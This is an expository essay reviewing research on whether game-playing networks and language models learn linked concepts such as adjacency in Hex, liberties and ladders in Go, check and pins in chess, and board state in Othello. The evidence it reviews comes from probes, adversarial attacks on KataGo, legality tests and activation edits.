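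The order of the improvements is less certain than it looks because the researchers dated each one to when the score had risen 5% over its starting value. A probe can get at least 50% accuracy by always guessing the more common answer, but a random move rarely passes a test that accepts only one reply, so a 5% rise in one score isn't comparable to a 5% rise in the other.

The result most relevant to linked concepts concerns adjacency, or which cells touch. The network's first layer receives the board as a flat list of cells, so before training, its design does not relate a cell more closely to its neighbours than to cells on the far side of the board.

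To find out when the network learned this, Lovering and colleagues looked at the vector of weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ that the first layer applies to the current player's piece on each cell $i$. The dot product $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j$ tends to be large when pieces on cells $i$ and $j$ affect the first layer in similar ways. For each cell, the researchers ranked the other cells by this dot product and compared the ranking with the real distances.

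The match began to improve about halfway through training, after the first gains in play and at about the same time as the probes did. By three quarters of the way through, nearly all the closest cells on this measure were true neighbours. The match later became complete, then worsened slightly as some cells along the top and bottom edges became closest to cells two steps away.

In an online summary of the study, Lovering and colleagues write that this result rules out a simple account in which the network learns the board before the concepts. The result is evidence against the idea that a tidy map of the board must appear in the first layer before the agent can make any progress with bridges. But it doesn't show that the network used bridges without representing which cells touch.

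One reason is that the agent had information about adjacency from the start. The search program has the rules built in, so it can detect a completed chain and therefore which cells connect. The first gains in play came from the network and the search together, so the search could have supplied any information about adjacency that the network lacked. The policy's results without search would be a fairer comparison.

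The network might also represent adjacency somewhere other than the first layer. Later layers can combine information about two cells even if their first-layer weights are quite different. The dot product also measures how similar those weights are, rather than whether the cells touch. Weights for neighbouring cells may become alike because pieces there often serve similar purposes. A network could also represent that two cells touch and still benefit from giving them different weights.

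The network could even learn to complete bridges without a general concept of adjacency. On a 9 × 9 board, a bridge between two pieces can occur in only 176 places, and each requires two replies, one for each cell the opponent might take. A network could plausibly learn all 352 replies separately. One could test for a more general concept by training a probe on bridges in one half of the board and trying it on the other half. This network doesn't share weights between different parts of the board, so success would be hard to explain by its architecture.

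The timing of learning is also weak evidence of whether the larger patterns depend on the bridge. Lovering and colleagues found no obvious order among the concepts, which seemed to develop in parallel, but they averaged the results for the bridge with those for the crescent, trapezoid and span. If the network learned the bridge shortly before the patterns that contain it, the average would not show it.

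The researchers also acknowledge that they ran no causal test. They didn't check whether the agent plays the wrong move on the boards where a probe fails to find the concept, and they didn't alter the activations to see whether its play changed.

### Groups, liberties and ladders in Go

In Hex, search may have made up for a gap in what the network had learned, but in Go some gaps have remained even with very deep search.

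Players of Go take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 × 19. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. If $N(x)$ is the set of empty points next to stone $x$, the number of liberties of a group $G$ is

$$L(G)=\left|\,\bigcup_{x\in G}N(x)\,\right|.$$

An empty point counts as one liberty, however many of the group's stones it touches. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

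Networks that play Go represent at least some of the concepts that human commentators use. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used 10,000 games with human comments to train probes on two networks. The probes could predict to some extent from the networks' activations when a commentator would mention a term such as "atari".

In a Go ladder, the attacker chases a group that is in atari. Each time the defender extends the group, it gains a second liberty, and the attacker fills one of the two to put it back in atari. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. If the defender already has a stone in the path, the group can connect to it and escape, so one distant stone can decide the outcome, as one distant piece can in a chess pin.

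ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Yet it often mishandled ladders, which beginners learn about early, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

The difficulty seems to depend partly on the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with a hybrid that also has transformer blocks, which can relate distant points on the board in a single step. Both were trained on the same million games between strong human players. The researchers then froze the networks and trained an extra output on each to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder. The predictions were right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid.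 These figures can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing, because an output too close to the middle of the scale counted as wrong.

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program similar to AlphaZero, has a mechanism for judging whether a stone breaks a ladder. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traced this mechanism to a small set of components, including one channel very early in the network (a set of activations with one number for each point on the board) that mattered far more than the rest. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, doesn't need such a mechanism because its designer included information about ladders in the network's input. Good ladder play by KataGo is therefore weak evidence that its network learned how ladders follow from groups and liberties.

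### Ring-shaped groups

A more serious failure involves groups that form a large ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to play far better than any human. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo doesn't detect that its ring-shaped group is in danger. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group.

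Later defences have reduced the problem but not removed it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives further results. In the table, visits measure how much the defending program searched before each move.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
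| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Adversarial policies in Go* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
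| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| A transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows use different attackers, so they don't form a trend, and the 72% comes from only 50 games. But even ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, didn't reliably prevent KataGo from losing. Search applies the rules correctly, but it can't examine every line of play, and it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the doomed group as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the capture until it is close.

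### What the network gets wrong about a ring

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on LessWrong. Because a convolution combines only neighbouring points, the network could count a large group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. Suppose that each liberty belongs to just one stone in the count, and that stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ of them. A simplified version of the calculation, with totals moving in one direction from a start of zero, is

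$$c_i^{(t+1)} = c_{i-1}^{(t)}+\ell_i .$$

In a row of stones, the total at the far end settles at the right number because nothing arrives from beyond the first stone. A ring has no first stone, so the totals keep rising as the same liberties are counted again. In a ring with 20 stones and 6 liberties, each total reaches 6 after 20 steps and 12 after 40. The network would then greatly overestimate the group's safety. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would rarely penalise this mistake.

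A contributor to a related discussion, *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, compares this to a common programming error. Code that explores a network of points is shorter and needs less memory if it doesn't record the points it has visited, but it fails when the network contains a loop. The contributor offers no direct evidence for this hypothesis.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, KataGo judged the position correctly, whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the group. Another participant had doubted the theory because KataGo can handle simpler groups with liberties inside them. Wu replied that this is expected if the ring itself causes the error.

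Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, which completes the ring in one of them. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply in the 26th. Breaking the ring and training KataGo on ring positions changed those channels in similar ways. This suggests that the error arises in the 26th layer, but they didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed.

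Miscounting liberties may not be the full explanation, since KataGo's input already includes some information about them. In the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu recommends studying eyes instead. If the network counted a single eye twice around the ring, it would treat the group as having two eyes and being safe whatever surrounded it. He also expects networks to track something less exact than the number of liberties, such as how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group.

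On either version, the network handles groups, liberties and eyes well in ordinary positions, but it fails to get from the facts around each stone to a correct judgement about the whole group. A person who understands that step can apply it to a ring-shaped group without having seen one before.

### Architecture, self-play or rare positions

To test whether the error comes entirely from the way convolutions pass information, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play. With deep search, it played at roughly the level of top human players. An attacker adapted to the transformer won 78% of games, and the transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched less. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and suggest that self-play is a likely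 one, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

Architecture still seems to make a difference. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, games started from positions that already contained a ring, and the original attacker won 70% of them against the convolutional network but only 24% against the hybrid. The hybrid had an easier task than Tseng's transformer because the attacker had not trained against the hybrid. The two studies are compatible if architecture affects how easily a network learns to judge rings and other causes determine whether it learns at all.

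Ju's results also suggest that self-play is not the only cause. Both of those networks learned from human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of the time. It was much weaker than KataGo, so it may have lost some games for other reasons. But large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, which could explain the failures of all three kinds of network.

If rarity is the main cause, more examples should help, and they do up to a point. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 of its games against a version using just 32 visits per move. But after further training, the attacker began winning again by exploiting a slightly different form of the same weakness.

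Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker, given enough search, and kept beating the earlier ones. This counts against another explanation from the LessWrong discussion, that the network learns to avoid rings in one part of the board and forgets this when the attacker moves elsewhere. The test isn't decisive, because KataGo's training data still included games from the earlier rounds.

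The new attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and the positions about equally easy to defend, but what KataGo learned from one version didn't carry over smoothly to the next. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect KataGo completely. Even then, only tests on unfamiliar rings would show whether it had learned to count each liberty once or had just memorised more shapes.

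## Testing language models on the rules of board games

KataGo misjudges rings but never plays an illegal move, because its program masks illegal moves. A language model trained only on game records has no such mask, so its illegal moves can show which rules it hasn't learned.

### Four kinds of illegal move

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. Their notation gives only the squares where each move starts and ends, so f1b5 moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. This let them test where the model would move a particular piece by giving it the first part of a game followed by the piece's current square, such as f1, and taking its next prediction as the destination. They tested each of 1,000 positions twice, once with the piece that moved next in the real game and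 once with another piece that had a legal move.

After training on all 200,000 games, the model chose a legal square for 97.7% of the pieces that had actually moved and 91.9% of the others. Toshniwal and colleagues sorted its mistakes into four kinds. A handful were moves that no chess piece can make. In the second kind, the piece moved in a way that its kind can't, and in the third, another piece blocked its path. In the fourth, the move followed the rules for that piece but left the player's own king in check.

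Mistakes that leave the king in check are the most useful for studying linked concepts, because the model gets the piece's movement right and is wrong only about the king's safety. In the earlier formula for legal moves, CanMove is true for these mistakes, but so is Check($s_m$). Excluding the few impossible moves, they made up 12 of the 23 mistakes for pieces that had actually moved and 49 of the 79 for other pieces.

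Mistakes about the king made up a much smaller share, 40 of 256, when the model had trained on only 15,000 games and had to move the same piece as in the real game. Training on 200,000 games cut the mistakes about how a piece moves from 168 to 1, but cut those about the king only from 40 to 12. The model evidently learned how each piece moves much more easily than it learned to keep the king safe, which depends on several pieces at once.

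The researchers also divided the mistakes about the king by whether it was in check before the move and whether it was the piece being moved.

| Situation | Mistakes, piece that really moved | Mistakes, another piece |
|---|---|---|
| In check, king moves | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| In check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, king moves | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

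In the second row, where the move has to block the check or capture the attacker, the model failed in 27% of cases for the piece that had really moved and 48% for other pieces. In one example, the only legal move for Black's queen was to block on c7, but the model put it on c6. A model that ignored checks would probably have done worse, since usually only one or two of the squares a piece can reach would stop the check. So the model had learned something about answering checks, but it was far from reliable.

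The last row looks like a perfect score on pins, because a piece that exposes a king not already in check has normally left the line of a pin. But the researchers asked only about pieces that had a legal move. A pinned knight never has one, and neither does a bishop pinned by a rook, so the test left out the clearest cases. (The paper does illustrate this kind of mistake, with a bishop that exposes its king to an enemy bishop, although the table contains none.)

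A better test of pins would measure the probability the model gives to the pinned piece's square as the start of the next move. In the worked position, the probability of e3 should be close to zero, and it should be higher if Black's rook had gone to a8 instead of e8 earlier in the game. Both versions can be complete legal games, so this pair avoids the clash with earlier positions that makes minimal pairs difficult for AlphaZero.

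A model might also leave its king in check because it has failed to track the attacker's position. The researchers could partly test for this with a version of the model whose training data included occasional letters for piece types. Given one of these letters, this version output the square of a movable piece of that type at least 99.6% of the time. It could therefore locate the player's own pieces, but a check comes from an enemy piece, so failure to track the attacker remains a possible explanation.

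Toshniwal and colleagues asked about two pieces in each position but counted the mistakes for each separately. One could compute a joint score by taking every position where the king is in check and asking about each piece that could end the check. This would show whether a model that finds the king's escape squares also finds the moves that block the check.

### When nearly every move is legal

Models trained on more games make far fewer illegal moves, but a model can make mostly legal moves without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

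The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it more than some minimum probability. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after the sequence of moves $s$. The first test, compression, checks whether $L(s_1)$ and $L(s_2)$ are the same when $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same position, as they should be. The second test, distinction, takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the two sets differ in the right continuations. The random Connect Four player fails the distinction test completely, because it accepts the same continuations after every sequence of moves.

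Chess openings offer a good example for pins:

```
1. d4 Nf6   2. c4 e6    3. Nc3 Bb4
1. c4 e6    2. Nc3 Bb4  3. d4 Nf6
```

Both sequences reach the same position, in which Black's bishop on b4 pins the knight on c3 to the king on e1. In the first, Black creates the pin by moving the bishop to b4. In the second, the bishop is already there when White moves the pawn from d2 to d4 and opens the line to the king. A model that had learned to associate the pin only with the bishop's arrival might accept the illegal move Nb5 after the second sequence but not after the first, and so fail the compression test.

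For the distinction test, one could replace White's d4 in the second sequence with e3. The pawn on d2 still shields the king, so Nb5 is legal. A model that has learned the pin should treat Nb5 as legal here and as illegal when the pawn has left d2.

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained in an earlier study, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two models scored similarly on the usual measures, the rate of legal moves and the accuracy of probes for the board. The synthetic model also did well on both new tests, but the championship model did badly on both. When two openings led to the same board, the championship model usually failed to treat them alike.

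The difference affected how the models played when the researchers replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves and let it continue. The synthetic model still produced almost perfectly legal games, while the championship model failed immediately. Like KataGo when it faced rings, the championship model had seen too little outside ordinary play.

A model can also pass one test and fail the other. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, and almost every turn it predicted was possible. It scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on the measures of distinction, so it could tell different places apart. But it scored only 0.50 on compression, because it often failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

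If a model's judgement of the knight on c3 depends on the order of the moves, it isn't judging the position alone. But a poor compression score doesn't show which concept caused it, because any difference in the accepted continuations lowers the score. To test for pins specifically, one would have to look only at continuations that begin by moving a pinned piece.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reported more favourable results. They trained seven language models on Othello records and concluded that the models had learned the layout of the board. They report accuracy of up to 99% on a test that links the models' representations to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features. These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a model can represent the board well and still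 predict moves that depend too much on how the game reached that position.

### Forcing an illegal move

The compression test has a weakness when a model has been trained on good games. Such a model gives low probability to bad moves as well as illegal ones, so whether it accepts a continuation depends heavily on the minimum probability the experimenter sets. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid this threshold in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Their attacker plays White and picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the model's most probable reply is ever illegal.

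They trained 24 chess models, varying the set of games and the training method. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The attacker still got every model to make illegal moves. It succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games, and in just under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games.

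The second model's advantage shrank in unfamiliar positions. When each game began with 30 random legal moves by each player, the attacker's success rate rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had seemed reliable because it steered games towards positions like those in its training data. Many of their models also suddenly became unreliable once a game was longer than any in the training data, although the rules don't change with the length of a game.

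Another of their attacks helps separate mistakes about the rules from mistakes about where the pieces are. The researchers trained a probe to read the board from each model's activations, and the attacker chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible. About 19% of the illegal replies by the model trained on human games were legal on the board the probe read out. The rest were illegal even on that board, so losing track of the pieces doesn't easily explain them. However, the study found little sign that the models use the information the probe reads, so they may have chosen moves from a different, less accurate record of the board.

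The success rates combine every kind of illegal move. Sorting the replies into Toshniwal's categories would show how often the attacker wins by making the model overlook a check or a pin rather than forget a piece.

### Questions about check, pins and forks

General language models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on writing about chess as well as records of games, so researchers can ask them about a position in words. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,500 such questions, divided into 50 tasks in five categories: basic rules, tactical patterns, short tactics, evaluating positions and choosing the right commentary. Each question describes the position in a standard one-line code, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from the moves.

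Several tasks concern concepts from the check cluster, though the prompts supply some of the knowledge they might have tested.

| Task | What the model has to give | What the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Check | the pieces giving check | that there is a check |
| Legal moves | every legal move, for one piece or for all | nothing about pins or checks |
| Controlled squares | the empty squares a piece can move to | that a piece pinned to its king can't move |
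| Pins | every absolute pin | a definition of an absolute pin |
| Double checks | every move that gives double check | that two pieces then give check |

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models, some of them both with and without extended written reasoning before the answer. The best was OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning, which answered 79.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 44.0% without extended reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 97% on the basic rules but only 40% on evaluating positions, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. The models as a group did worst on short tactics, averaging 17.4%.

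These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show the limits of current ones. GPT-5 already scored 97% on basic rules, which left little room for improvement. The marking was also strict, so an answer that listed 29 of a position's 30 legal moves counted as wrong.

Some wrong answers came from misreading the position. When the researchers added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, the overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A wrong answer about a pin may therefore come from a mistake about where the rook is.

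The answer key also mishandles pins, because its specification counts a pinned piece as controlling no squares. But a rook pinned along a file can still move along that file, as in the earlier example with a white rook on e3. In such positions, a model that wrongly assumed pinned pieces can never move would get the mark. A model that correctly listed the rook's squares would lose it, even though the same squares belong in the right answer to the question about legal moves.

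The category scores don't show whether a model that understands pins also understands checks. Within the categories for rules and patterns, Wen and colleagues used each puzzle for only one question, so a model identifies the check in one position and lists legal moves in another. The averages can also hide a serious gap in one task. The basic rules cover 11 tasks with 100 questions each, so a model that scores 97% overall gets about 33 answers wrong. If all 33 were about check, the model would have got a third of the check questions wrong.

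### Defining a pin and applying the definition

A language model can often recite the definition of a concept because the definition appears many times in its training data. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this can create a false appearance of understanding. They call questions "keystone questions" if answering them correctly normally indicates that someone understands a concept. They find that models can answer these questions correctly without understanding the concept, and conclude that researchers need to re-examine widely trusted benchmarks.

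A language model may use the word "check" correctly, and even explain what it means, without understanding it. A correct definition is much better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. Someone who can explain that a pinned piece may not expose its king will usually see why the bishop in the worked position can't capture on f2, or will at least recognise the mistake when someone points it out.

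The approach should carry over well to chess. An experimenter could first ask a model to define an absolute pin. If the definition was right, the next questions would ask it to find the pins in a position, list the pinned piece's legal moves, and move one piece so that the pin disappears. The useful figure is

$$P(\text{wrong application}\mid\text{right definition}),$$

measured separately for each type of question. A chess program could mark the answers, whereas many everyday concepts need a human judge. To reduce mistakes about the board, the prompt should include a list of pieces.

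Chess players would have to answer the same questions for comparison. Beginners may also define a pin correctly and then let a pinned piece capture, especially when the capture looks attractive. A model that defines a pin correctly but misapplies it is surprising only if people who give equally good definitions make fewer such mistakes or different ones.

With small changes, this test could also measure whether a model grasps several concepts together. ChessQA's programs can already find the legal moves, checking pieces and pins in a position, so one could ask a model about all three in the same position and count contradictions, as described earlier. Each question should go to the model in a separate conversation. If a model answers them all at once, it can copy its conclusion about a pin into its answer about legal moves, and the two answers will agree even if the conclusion is wrong.

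### Explanations that have to fit new positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested much newer models on a different use of concepts. They asked models to explain why one chess move is better than another by naming motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks. The models had to write each motif as a short program that returns true or false for any position, so that the explanations could be tested.

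For each of 100 starting positions, the researchers used Stockfish to continue the game after the best move and after a weaker one. A good motif should be true of positions where the player still has the advantage and false of positions where the player has lost it. The model saw four positions of each kind. The researchers then tested its motifs on 24 new positions: eight with the advantage, eight that followed the weaker first move, and eight "nearby negatives", in which the player played the best move first but lost the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

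Explanations that rely on irrelevant details fail on the nearby negatives. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, proposed a motif that required only White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted the examples but also fitted every nearby negative, so it scored zero. Across eight models, average scores for this direct method ranged from 0.03 to 0.17, and Fable 5 had the lowest.

Press and Golubev then gave the models a procedure called BinProp. A model proposes motifs one at a time, and a program tests each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The program keeps a motif if it is true of winning positions over one percentage point more often than of losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with the motifs already in the set. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks the motifs that best combine general usefulness with a good fit to the examples. Every model's score rose, to between 0.17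 and 0.30, and Fable 5 now had the highest. All eight models also improved on Go, with motifs such as the difference between the number of stones each player has in groups with only one or two liberties.

These scores are difficult to interpret as measures of understanding. Suppose a program answered true or false at random for each position, and let $X$ be the number it gets right in a group of eight. Its average score would be

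$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}P(X\ge k)^3\approx 0.35,$$

which is higher than any model's average in chess with either method. Sensible motifs can score lower because the positions in a test come from the same game and look alike. A motif that is true of one is often true of nearly all, and it then fails on at least one group. BinProp's improvement could partly reflect motifs that vary more between similar positions, even if they explain the advantage no better.

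Two other results suggest that there is more to it. Higher-scoring sets of motifs more often matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 60% of their answers, though the 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9% includes an even split.

The study offers little evidence about the check cluster because its test leaves out every position in which either king is in check. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, did find one motif that includes pins, along with discovered attacks and other threats along lines. That motif was true of winning positions only 1.16 percentage points more often than of losing ones, barely enough for BinProp to keep it. A model that understood pins perfectly might never propose them in this test, because a pin on its own is a weak sign of who is winning.

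BinProp tests all its motifs on the same positions and measures how often they occur together. But the computer applies the motifs, so the overlaps show how the written definitions are related, not whether the model would judge a position consistently. BinProp also tends not to keep closely related motifs together. If more than 70% of the winning positions with a new motif also have an existing one, it keeps only the better predictor. For example, every check by a pawn is a check, so if check were already in the set, BinProp could add check by a pawn only by removing check.

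## Changing a concept inside the network

A probe can find information about a pin in a network's activations even if the network never uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that they no longer indicate a pin, let the network finish its calculation and see how the probabilities of its moves change. If a move that the pin had ruled out becomes likely, the information was affecting the network's choice of move.

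Interventions are also the most direct test of whether concepts are connected. If they are, changing one concept should change only the concepts that depend on it. For example, removing the network's representation of a pin should make it treat the pinned piece as free to move, but a probe for check should still detect a check from a pawn. Accurate probes can't show this connection on their own, because their outputs will mostly be consistent with one another however the network computes the concepts.

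### How an edit works

Most edits start from a linear probe. The probe's weights for a property give a direction $\mathbf{d}$, and moving the activations $\mathbf{z}$ along it makes the probe more confident that the property is present:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit, and a negative value removes the property instead of adding it. The later layers compute from $\mathbf{z}'$, and the researcher compares the network's output with what the rules require in the edited position.

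An Othello example illustrates this comparison. Black has opened with d3, which turned the disc on d4 black, and it is White's turn. Othello players number the rows from the top.

```
   c d e f
2  . . . .
3  . B . .
4  . B B .
5  . B W .
6  . . . .
```

White has three legal moves, c3, c5 and e3, each of which traps one black disc against the white disc on e5. Suppose an edit changes d5 from black to white in the network's activations, while the list of moves it receives as input stays the same. On the edited board, c5 is illegal because it no longer traps anything. Two new moves are legal: d2, which traps d3 and d4, and f3, which traps e4. c3 and e3 don't depend on d5, so they should remain likely.

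This board can't arise in play, because Black's opening move would have trapped nothing, which is illegal. If the network's predictions still match the rules, they can't be memorized moves that people or programs played on this board.

Many edits leave most legal moves unchanged, so researchers also score the unedited network's predictions against the edited board as a baseline. They usually take the network's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and count as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. In the example, $N$ is 4, and a network unaffected by the edit would include c5 and miss d2, f3 or both, making at least two errors.

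### Editing an Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran this experiment on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that receives only a list of moves. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, after which its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a version trained without any games that started with a particular one of them made illegal top predictions 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the model's accuracy.

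Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%. Probes with an extra layer reduced this to 1.7%. Such a probe doesn't supply a single direction to add to the activations, so Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe output the colour they wanted.

Editing one layer wasn't enough. In one illustrated case, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, which worked best when they started from the fourth layer.

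Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler method for the same network. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the colour labels, and adding a direction to the activations at every layer was enough to change the network's representation of the board. A researcher looking for the concept of check in a chess network could similarly choose the wrong labels by marking positions "White is in check" when the network represents "the side to move is in check".

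The table gives the average number of errors per position.

| Edit | Study | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
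| Change a disc late in the game | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove the signal that a disc has just flipped | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

With this scoring, every illegal move in the top $N$ pushes out a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edited positions had none. The edits worked just as well on the 1,000 boards that can't arise in play as on the 1,000 that can. However, each edit changed only one disc, so many lines on even the unreachable boards would have been familiar.

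The linear edits are better evidence of a connection than the earlier edits. Nanda and colleagues add the same direction each time they change a given square in a given way, whatever the rest of the board looks like. In the example above, changing d5 makes f3 legal only because there is a black disc on e4. A fixed direction can't contain information about what is on e4, so the network must be combining the edited disc with the others.

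The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether concepts are linked. When a move captures discs, the network represents which discs have just flipped as well as their new colours. Removing the "flipped" signal for one disc made the predicted moves fit a board where that disc had kept its old colour, though less reliably than editing the colour itself. Checking the colour probe after this edit would show whether the network uses one concept to compute the other or whether both affect the moves separately.

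Li and colleagues also used edits to find which discs a prediction depends on. They changed each disc in turn and measured how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In their examples from the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For a network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

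### How far the Othello results extend

The original result was open to doubt because its probe had an extra layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, points out that such a probe might itself compute the board from simpler information in the activations. Later linear probes largely resolve this doubt because they do much less computation of their own.

The result also depends on the training data. According to Karvonen, Nanda and colleagues got poor results with their method on the network trained on human games. Vafa and colleagues found that this network often treated move sequences differently even when they led to the same board, so it may not have had a consistent representation of the board to edit.

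*MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the linear edits on transformers trained on several versions of Othello with different rules. Its most useful test uses a probe trained on one version to edit boards in another. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with that version's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A low similarity between the directions for check by a rook and check by a pawn would therefore be weak evidence that the network represents them as separate concepts. Using each direction to edit the other kind of check would be a better test.

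One could also combine edits. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes changing several discs at once by adding their directions together, and uses only edits that change the set of legal moves. In chess, researchers could similarly add a pin and a check, first separately and then together, and test whether the predicted moves obey both restrictions.

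*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the probes and edits that Othello-GPT has a "systematic understanding" of the game. The experiments show that the network uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves. But a disc's colour is a basic fact about the board, more like a rook's position in chess than a pin. A network could predict legal moves directly from the discs, without any intermediate concept.

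### Erasing a chess piece

Karvonen (2024) carried out the closest experiment in chess, reported in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million human games. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on its activations identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network.

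In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five moves. He explains in a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, that he didn't erase a random piece because most of the network's likely moves would still be legal, so legal moves would be weak evidence that the edit had worked.

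| 16-layer network | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Part of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0% has a simple explanation. Most of the unedited network's failures were attempts to move the missing piece, so an edit that only made it less likely to move that piece would have prevented most of them.

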